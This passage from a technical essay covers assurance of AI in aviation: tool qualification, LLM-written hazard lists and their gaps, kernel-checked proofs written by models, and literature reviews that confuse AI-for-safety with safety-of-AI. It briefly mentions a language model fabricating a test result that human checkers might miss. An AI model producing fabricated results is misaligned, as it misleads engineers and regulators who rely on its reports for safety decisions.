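DO-178C's criteria apply to steps in software development. ARP4761A covers hazard analysis, and airlines search incident reports long after the software is finished, so the table gives no TQL for a network that does either task.

In its September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA proposed a broader principle for AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is for discussion and is not a rule, but it extends the logic of DO-178C to any kind of aviation work.

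The FAA holds companies responsible for their evidence, however they produced it. So a company that skips tool qualification because it checks all of the tool's output is still liable for any errors its checkers miss, such as a fabricated test result from a language model. The FAA also advises against describing AI in human terms, partly because this can obscure who is responsible.

Full verification is demanding. Suppose an airline's language model reads 10,000 incident reports and picks out 200 that concern runway alerts. An analyst can read all 200 and discard the irrelevant ones, but this does not verify the search, because the model may have missed relevant reports among the other 9,800. If the analyst reads a random 300 of those and finds none relevant, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the remaining reports are relevant, which is up to 98 missed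 reports. A larger sample could lower this limit, and reading all 9,800 would reduce it to zero.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses a language model to generate hazard scenarios from reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. If each scenario can be traced to a report, a reviewer can check that the report supports it. Missed hazards are harder to check for, because there is no set of discarded hazards to sample and some hazards have never appeared in any report.

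### Hazard lists written by language models

A missing entry in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to a failure condition, can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a language model draws up a fault tree for a silent failure of the runway alert and lists two causes, a faulty receiver (2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour) and a faulty processor (3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour). The total of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour meets the target of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition. If the model has left out an outdated airport map, which causes a silent failure at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the true total is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the alert misses its target. A reviewer who checks only the two listed causes and the addition will not find the omission.

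Most published figures concern the entries that models do write. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of a language model's answers about hazards. Qi and colleagues tried four models on HAZOP, a process-industry method that examines deviations such as "too much flow", and found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions (commands that could cause harm in some circumstances) that ChatGPT-4 produced. Today's models are stronger, so these percentages are probably out of date.

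The largest recent test comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard cases from industrial projects under ISO 26262, all involving a car that drives off or accelerates when it shouldn't. Certified safety engineers had written the original analyses, and two more reviewed each case. The team gave nine language models 1,000 of the cases to analyse. Each model received three solved examples and a description of the situation, including the road, the weather, the speeds and the people nearby. It had to describe the hazard and then rate its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm.

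In ISO 26262, those ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest (the reverse of aviation's order). When every rating is at least 1, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. If a case deserves a 3 for each rating, the level is C. If a model wrongly rates controllability as 1, meaning that drivers could easily cope, the level falls to A.

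| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best score for identifying the people at risk (0 to 1) | 1.00 |
| Best score for matching the experts' chain of cause and effect (0 to 1) | 0.20 |
| Best share of cases with the right integrity level | 53% |
| Best score for integrity level with rare levels counted equally (macro-F1, 0 to 1) | 0.26 |
| Cases at levels A to C that models rated QM, all models together | 14.9% |
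| The same, when the team told models to write out their reasoning first | 41.0% |

The last two rows are the most worrying, because an engineer who accepted a QM rating would apply no special safety measures. Among the cases experts had rated level C, the highest in the collection, asking for written reasoning raised the share rated QM from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. For comparison, the two human reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the items they reviewed, although they could see existing expert answers and the models could not.

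Wu and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited to hazard exploration and documentation than to risk rating, and describe the hazard descriptions as plausible. Given the score of 0.20, I doubt the descriptions are much more than plausible. The models nearly always identified who might be hurt but seldom gave the experts' account of how. Wu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to details of the situation that the models left out. The study also provides little evidence about whether models miss hazards, because every prompt included what had gone wrong with the car, and an engineer starting from scratch wouldn't have that information.

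Siddique argues that nobody can verify before a product enters service that a hazard list is complete, and that a list from a language model makes reviewers less likely to notice the gaps. Reviewers tend to think in the list's categories and spend most of their effort checking its entries (Siddique estimates 60 to 70 per cent). They also doubt hazards that only they have found, and managers who have seen a list appear in minutes may allow less time for the rest of the analysis.

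Suppose a system has 100 hazards. An engineer working alone finds 70 of them, and a language model finds 60.

| How they work | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 70 |
| Separately, then combine their lists; engineer finds 70% of what the model missed | 88 |
| Engineer starts from the model's list and finds 50% of what it missed | 80 |
| Engineer starts from the model's list and finds 20% of what it missed | 68 |

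The break-even point is 25 per cent. Below that, the engineer would have done better without the model, even if every entry on its list was correct. Siddique recommends that engineers do their own analysis before they see the model's, or that the model handle only formatting and cross-references. This advice rests on a mathematical model of the collaboration between engineer and AI, and on research in other fields. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that were beyond the AI. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on hazard analysis.

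The argument affects how to read EASA's principle, because a reviewer who begins with the model's list is not really verifying it independently. A second team that did its own analysis without seeing the list would provide independent verification, but the company would then have paid for a full human analysis. The model would have saved little work, though it may still have improved the analysis.

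Some tools report how complete their analyses are. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a language-model tool for STPA, a method for identifying how a controller could cause harm by giving, withholding or mistiming each command in a system. The researchers had the tool analyse itself. It listed 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions, linked every action to a hazard and derived a safety constraint from each action. About three-quarters of the constraints cited a reference that a reader could check. These figures show that the tool completed the steps in its own scheme, but not whether it missed any hazards. When the researchers ran models from five vendors on hardware systems, thoroughness varied more than threefold. A company that used only the least thorough model would have had no obvious sign that its analysis was less thorough than the others.

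An incomplete list can still be useful. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that language models can make hazard analysis manageable for teams that build ordinary applications with machine learning. Such a team might otherwise do no hazard analysis, and would be better off with an incomplete list. For an airliner, engineers can add hazards from the model's list to the safety assessment after confirming each one, but the list is not evidence that the assessment is complete.

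### Proofs written by a network and checked by a small program

A mathematical proof can be checked completely. Suppose an unreliable source reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding the two factors takes some work, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer, however unreliable the source. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean extend this to long arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If one step out of a million is wrong or missing, the kernel rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models, since it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense".

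Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. They began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned 239 of these tests into statements that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks. Claude also patched bugs found during the work.

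Claude had not been assessed against a safety standard, and it did not need to be for this purpose, because the kernel checks the whole proof independently of the model. This is a clear case of the full and independent verification that EASA asks for. Failures are also easy to see here, whereas a language model that fails to think of a hazard leaves no record of the omission. Claude could not complete the proofs for some of the programs, and Anthropic is publishing the statements it could not prove.

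### What a checked proof leaves to trust

To use such a proof for airborne software, a developer would have to qualify the checker instead of the network. If the proof only replaced a review of the same code, the checker would fall under criterion 3. If the proof also justified dropping some tests, the checker would fall under criterion 2 and need TQL-4 at levels A and B. Qualification should be feasible because a kernel is a conventional program with a precise task, but a faulty kernel could accept an invalid proof.

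People also have to trust the statement that the kernel checked. A runway alert program could satisfy "the program never crashes" and still never sound an alert. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and that writing those well has become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. Anthropic and Theorem took their statements from existing tests, which limited the room for error. If a language model also chose the statements, engineers would have the same problem as with the hazard list, since they could read every property on it but not know which were missing. The choice of properties depends on the hazard analysis in any case, because people don't set out to prove the absence of a danger they haven't thought of.

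The material that people must trust can be much shorter than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app. The models wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. Those 26,000 lines are still a lot to read, and a mistake in one of them could make a valid proof misleading.

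The remaining assumptions concern the computer. The Anthropic proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified description of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. An avionics developer would need an equally careful description of the aircraft's processor and operating system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that working with compiled code removes one assumption, because engineers no longer have to trust the compiler that translated the program into machine code.

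Errors do occur outside these boundaries. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a common data compression program. According to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. The test did find two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover, including a buffer overflow (writing data past the end of its allocated memory) in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. This is an excellent result for the proofs, but bugs in the parts they don't cover can still crash a user's program.

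A developer could write a useful property for the conventional runway alert, for example that the alert sounds whenever touchdown is less than 30 seconds away and a vehicle's broadcast position is on the runway. A language model might well prove that the compiled code satisfies this property. Nobody can write the corresponding property for the camera version, because no formula identifies the pictures that contain a truck. Proofs written by AI could therefore make it much easier to assure the conventional software around a network, such as a geofence monitor or a program that compares two networks' outputs, but they would not establish whether the network detects the truck.

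## How and why research papers mix the two claims

Papers often use the same words to describe a network that spots trucks, a language model that lists hazards, and a program that proves a network satisfies a rule, all of which combine AI with safety. Silva Neto and colleagues tried to sort this literature in a 2022 review, and their categories come close to the distinction between using AI for a safety task and showing that people can rely on the AI.

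### Sorting 5,090 papers

On 26 August 2022, they searched five academic databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained three kinds of term. One was a safety activity or product, such as "hazard analysis" or "safety case". Another was a word for a systematic approach, such as "method" or "framework", and the last was a term from AI, such as "neural network". They excluded papers with words such as "earthquake" or "insurance", which usually pointed to other fields. This left 5,090 papers after they removed duplicates. They then read the title, abstract and keywords of each one, judged 4,112 irrelevant and sorted the other 978 into five categories:

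| Category | All papers to August 2022 | Papers in 2021 | Projection for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI applied in offline safety assurance, such as hazard analysis | 414 | 59 | 32 |
| AI in safety-critical functions, without evidence of safety assessment | 487 | 97 | 99 |
| Safety assurance of the AI itself | 329 | 84 | 72 |
| Background on AI in modern industry | 32 | 11 | 2 |
| AI in security functions that may affect safety | 29 | 6 | 6 |

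The categories overlap, so the 978 papers have 1,291 labels in total. The projection multiplies the count for the first 238 days of 2022 by 1.53. It may be too low if the databases add papers late.

The earliest relevant paper dates from 1986. At that time, researchers mostly used programs built on expert knowledge to look for faults in nuclear power stations and report them to operators, who decided what to do. In the early 2000s, machine learning began to replace these programs, and researchers increasingly let AI control equipment directly. Around then, Kurd and Kelly designed a neural network whose workings engineers could inspect, and later applied it to an aircraft engine. Silva Neto and colleagues regard this as the first meaningful attempt to show that an AI component meets its safety requirements.

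For about 30 years, researchers found ways to use AI for protection much faster than they found ways to establish that it could be trusted. Between 2008 and 2014, nearly all the growth in research was in the first two categories. Research on assuring the AI itself never exceeded four papers a year until 2016, but by 2021 it had almost caught up with research that only used AI in safety-critical functions.

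### What the counts leave open

The figure of 487 is not a count of papers that falsely claim safety assurance, because a paper can describe a runway camera and report its accuracy without claiming anything about assurance. An abstract may also omit an assessment that appears later in the paper. Silva Neto and colleagues read only the 329 papers in the assurance category in full, so they sorted the other 649 from about a paragraph each.

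The search terms also distort the results. They miss any paper that put a network in charge of a safety-critical function but used none of the listed assurance terms, so 487 is not a count of all such papers. They can also match papers that have little to do with assurance. For example, an abstract might begin, "We propose a neural network method for runway risk assessment," which contains all three kinds of term. The network might warn a crew that the runway ahead is dangerous, or help an analyst rank hazards at different airports. Or the paper might assess the risk of using the network. These are three different categories, and a reader could not tell from the sentence which one the paper belongs in.

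The review contains some more direct evidence that papers mix the two claims. Silva Neto and colleagues read the 329 papers and scored each from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the assurance of AI, with 0 or 1 meaning low relevance.

| Labels given from the abstract | Papers | Low relevance on full reading |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance and at least one other category | 161 | 73 (45%) |
| Assurance only | 168 | 42 (25%) |

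When an abstract seemed to fit more than one category, the paper was nearly twice as likely to have little to offer on assurance. This does not show that 73 teams exaggerated, because the reviewers deliberately kept a paper in the assurance category whenever they could not rule it out, and some of the errors come from that caution. About a fifth of the 329 papers did not explicitly mention AI, which probably also explains some of the low scores. The figures mainly show that specialists often cannot tell from an abstract which of the two subjects a paper addresses.

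Full reading does not always settle the matter. Several papers that the review discusses as leading examples of assurance also leave a gap between the two claims:

- Hussain and colleagues built DeepGuard, a network that watches the surroundings of a self-driving car and triggers a safe action when the situation looks abnormal. They judged its contribution to safety from scores such as precision and recall.
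- Kozal and Ksieniewicz trained a network to sort heartbeats into healthy ones and four kinds of irregular rhythm. They showed that correcting for the large excess of healthy examples improved the results, but did not rigorously define what level of performance would be safe for diagnosis.
- Lazarus and colleagues used machine learning to set the limits within which a drone may fly. No simulated drone left its limits, even in strong wind, but they did not discuss how to establish that the learned limits were themselves safe.
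- Corso and colleagues reviewed ways of using AI to choose tests for other AI systems, without discussing how to assure the AI that chooses the tests.

Silva Neto and colleagues point out most of these gaps. But they count black-box testing, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs, as one of five approaches to assurance. A paper can therefore be classed as assurance research even if it reports little more than good test scores.

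### Where other reviews drew the line

Some reviewers avoid mixing the two claims by excluding papers about using neural networks for safety tasks. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, accepted only papers that aimed to test or verify the network. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, rejected papers that used machine learning to improve something else, such as software testing or detecting distracted drivers. They also rejected papers that only improved a metric such as accuracy.

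Wang and Chung's *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems* is much less strict. It reviews papers that use AI to analyse the reliability of conventional equipment alongside papers that verify neural networks. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) groups papers by application and by how serious a failure would be, regardless of what they tried to prove.

| Review | Initial search results | Papers kept | Treatment of AI as a tool for safety work |
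|---|---|---|---|
| Silva Neto and colleagues | 5,090 | 978, including 329 on assurance | Separate category |
| Zhang and Li | 950 | 83, including 56 found through reference lists | Excluded |
| Tambon and colleagues | 13,464, with duplicates | 217 | Excluded |
| Wang and Chung | 3,087 | 92 | Included with the rest |
| Luettig and colleagues | 246, with duplicates | 70 | Included if it is an aerospace application |

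These totals measure different things because each team asked a different question. By the strictest count, little of the literature concerns a complete route to approval. Only 14 of the 217 papers that Tambon and colleagues kept proposed a way to certify a system directly. Most of the others addressed one technical problem, such as making a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

Tambon and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the distinction is hard to apply. Two of them used the same written rules to judge 1,463 papers independently, reading the abstract and, where necessary, the introduction and conclusion. They disagreed on 300 papers, almost twice as many as the 163 they both accepted, and both rejected the other 1,000. Some disagreements must have concerned other criteria, such as whether a method could apply to transport.

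None of these counts covers 2025 or 2026. The review by Luettig and colleagues runs to 2024, but its categories cannot show whether authors have become clearer about the two claims. Silva Neto and colleagues finished their search before ChatGPT's release, and the balance has probably shifted since then. They projected a fall in research on AI for offline safety work, but language models have made such work much easier to try.

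### Why the claims run together

These reviews were not meant to explain the confusion. Several circumstances that might cause it are well documented, but the claim that they do is mostly conjecture.

The best-documented reason for mixing the two claims is the lack of an accepted means of compliance. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that no method existed for certifying machine-learning software. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reported that many safety standards still did not directly consider machine learning, and that standards in some fields forbade certain uses of it. The aviation documents meant to fill the gap are still mostly drafts. Authors therefore have no finished standard for airborne networks to comply with, which is a good reason for a paper to contain no compliance evidence. This doesn't explain exaggeration well, though,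 because an author can always write that nobody has assessed the network yet.

The National Academies committee puts more weight on the separation between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, which it calls the most important finding of its report. It describes "minimal interaction" between the two professions, which have different methods, standards and cultures. It adds that machine-learning researchers have focused almost entirely on components in isolation, while safety engineers are responsible for whole systems.

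This is an expert committee's judgement, not a measurement, but the reviews support it. The papers that Tambon and colleagues studied were most often published at machine-learning conferences, and researchers most often tested their methods on standard image collections, such as handwritten digits and small pictures of animals and vehicles. ACAS Xu was the most common test case outside image recognition. Zhang and Li compared the 83 papers they reviewed with the properties listed for software developers to verify in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. No paper focused on defence against common cause failure, such as when fog makes both a controller and its monitor fail.

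However, Zhang and Li found a company author or a real industrial system in 47 of the 83 papers. So the divide is probably less between universities and companies than between people trained in machine learning and people trained in safety, some of whom may work for the same company. Because of this divide, an author could easily use "safe" without knowing what a safety engineer would take the word to imply. Nobody seems to have tested whether papers co-written by safety engineers make clearer claims.

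Accuracy is also convenient to report. A researcher with a labelled set of pictures can calculate it in minutes, compare it with other people's results and put it in the abstract. A hazard assessment requires knowledge of the aircraft, its crew and its operations, and produces no score for other researchers to improve on. This difference may tempt researchers to treat accuracy as a substitute for safety, which is a plausible conjecture. Tambon and colleagues had a rule to exclude papers that only improved such a score, so either their search returned such papers or they expected it to.

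Even experts who warn about the problem can compare numbers that measure different things. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, committee chair George Pappas says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while safety-critical systems need errors of 10⁻⁹. The committee's report makes the same comparison, using 97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first number is the share of pictures classified correctly and the second, in aviation, is a probability per flight hour, so the gap between them, though enormous, does not show how much the network must improve. The comparison is a useful warning to people who think 97 per cent sounds safe, but it would mislead an engineer who used it as a design target.

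The word "safety" adds to the confusion. The committee had to explain that it meant physical harm to people, property or the environment, because public discussion of "AI safety" also covers privacy, fairness and economic inequality. Within engineering, the word can refer either to the benefit a system brings or to the risk it creates. Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Literature Review About the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describe this split among researchers on self-driving cars. Some see AI as the main way to make driving safer, while others see it as a new difficulty in showing that a car is safe, and both views can be true of the same car.

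Terms for the systems also vary. Wang and Chung found papers that never used the phrase "safety-critical" even though they were about plainly safety-critical equipment, such as the valves that prevent blowouts in undersea oil wells. In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems*, Perez Cerrolaza et al. (2023) call the literature "vast and fragmented". The inconsistent vocabulary clearly makes papers harder to find and sort, but it is less clear that it misleads their authors.

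Another explanation is the order in which people design systems. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén argue in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* that people who adopt a new technology first ask what it can do, then build a system around that function instead of starting from the hazards. In their example, a team picks one of the best available image-recognition networks and trains it further until it is accurate enough for the task. In the usual safety assessment, as the National Academies list the steps, engineers identify hazards, judge the risks, decide how to reduce them and write safety requirements before they design the system.

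Whether a team starts from the function or the hazards can change what it builds. Forsberg and colleagues propose a "Smart Eye" that helps pilots land in poor visibility by recognising runway lights, surfaces and markings. A team that starts from the function would measure how many lights the system recognises, while one that starts from the hazards would soon notice that the aircraft could hit something that is not a light. With existing enhanced-vision equipment, pilots must not conclude that the way is clear just because the picture shows no obstacle. A network could find every runway light without reducing this hazard, and could make it worse if its success with the lights led the crew to stop looking. Two of the three authors work for the aircraft maker Saab, and their description of how teams behave is credible, but they support it with experience and an example rather than a survey.

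The cost of standards is the weakest of the explanations. Standards bodies sell many of the documents, and a university group with no plan to certify anything may not buy them. Complying with them costs far more, and Luettig and colleagues note that an application's business value has to justify the added cost of certification. The cost of compliance may explain why a research group does not carry out a full assessment, but there is no direct evidence that the price of a document leads anyone to confuse the two claims. EASA's guidance and the FAA's roadmap are free, and researchers can state which failures they did not consider without buying a standard.

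### What early research can reasonably omit

Researchers have good reason not to include certification evidence in every paper. Early experiments often test whether an idea works at all. If only one prototype in 50 reaches an aircraft, fully assessing all 50 would waste most of the effort on designs that nobody will use. Assessment would also be premature, because the assurance level depends on the aircraft, the crew's role and the surrounding equipment, and the researchers may not have chosen any of them yet.

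The National Academies committee also notes that acceptable risk changes as a technology matures. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today, and if they hadn't, there might have been no aircraft to regulate. Research on AI in safety-critical functions also gives assurance researchers systems to study. Many studies of ACAS Xu exist only because Julian and colleagues compressed its tables into neural networks at a time when no one could have shown that the networks were safe to fly.

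This is a sound reason to leave out certification evidence, but not to imply that it exists. "The network found 98 per cent of vehicles in our simulator" is a good research result, but it is not enough to support the claim that "the network ensures runway safety". Valentin found in 2022 that academic achievements were still far from what real certification would require. Authors should not be blamed for work that falls short of those requirements, provided the paper makes this clear.

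Some safety analysis is worth doing early because it takes little effort and can show that the team is solving the wrong problem. For example, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out how far away a runway camera must detect a truck.

### Questions to put to a paper

A reader can usually tell the two claims apart by asking what the authors say is safe, what happens if the network is wrong, who or what checks its output, which standard and level apply, and what evidence the paper offers. The answers below cover three aviation papers from 2026. Christensen and colleagues use networks for collision avoidance. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* uses a language model for safety analysis. Paul and colleagues assess a network that helps steer an aircraft along the runway after landing.

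| Question | Collision avoidance | Hazard scenarios | Runway steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Networks and stored exceptions together reproduce a table of advisories at every grid point | A reader can trace generated scenarios to incident reports | A proposed argument could support the safety of the whole steering system |
| What if the network errs? | The aircraft could receive a wrong advisory | Analysts could miss a hazard or pursue a false one | The aircraft could leave the runway |
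| Who or what checks it? | An exhaustive comparison before flight, and stored corrections during it | A reviewer, who can check the scenarios on the list but not those missing from it | A computer that compares three networks |
| Which standard and level? | Several of EASA's learning assurance objectives | DO-178C's tool levels do not cover this task | Level A; the Overarching Properties, which are not official guidance |
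| What is the evidence? | Agreement at all grid points | Links to source reports | Test errors in different light, and a list of failure conditions |

A paper's claim can be much narrower than its subject. Christensen and colleagues write about collision avoidance, but they prove only agreement with a table. Paul and colleagues come closest to a full safety argument, but the "level A" in their title is the level their system would need, and no regulator has granted it.

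The question about errors deserves the most attention, because one accuracy score can combine trivial mistakes with deadly ones. Luettig and colleagues show this well with ADIMA, a system that recognises which device someone has plugged into an aircraft's shared computers. It measures how the device's voltage changes with current. One neural network rejects unfamiliar devices, and another identifies the familiar ones, which in the trial were LEDs of different colours. The designers consider two uses, cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. Their assessment includes these failures:

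| Failure | Effect | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the colour of an LED | Minor inconvenience | No safety effect |
| Finds no devices, in cabin lighting | Emergency lights still provide enough light | No safety effect |
| Reports a working LED as broken | Early maintenance | Minor |
| Reports a broken LED as working | A light stays dark while the system believes it is on | Major |
| Finds no devices, in emergency lighting | Emergency lighting fails | Hazardous |
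| Treats some other device as an LED | Possible fire | Catastrophic |

Suppose two versions of ADIMA each identify 99 per cent of devices correctly. The first confuses red LEDs with orange ones, while the second occasionally sends current into a device that is not an LED. Only the second might start a fire, even though both are equally accurate.

Luettig and colleagues also answer the other questions. For emergency lighting, they call for redundant parts of different designs, so that no single fault can disable all the lights. They followed EASA's learning assurance process and report that they met key objectives, although many other objectives did not apply because those concern people working with AI. They also built an argument from the Overarching Properties, and doing so exposed several reasons to doubt the network. This is the researchers' own assessment, not a regulator's, but readers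 can see what they examined and disagree with the assessment.

One could dispute level D for the cabin lights, because the assessment does not restrict the fire hazard to emergency lighting. If the cabin version can also misidentify another device as an LED and start a fire, level D is much too low, unless something else, such as a hardware limit on the current, prevents the fire.
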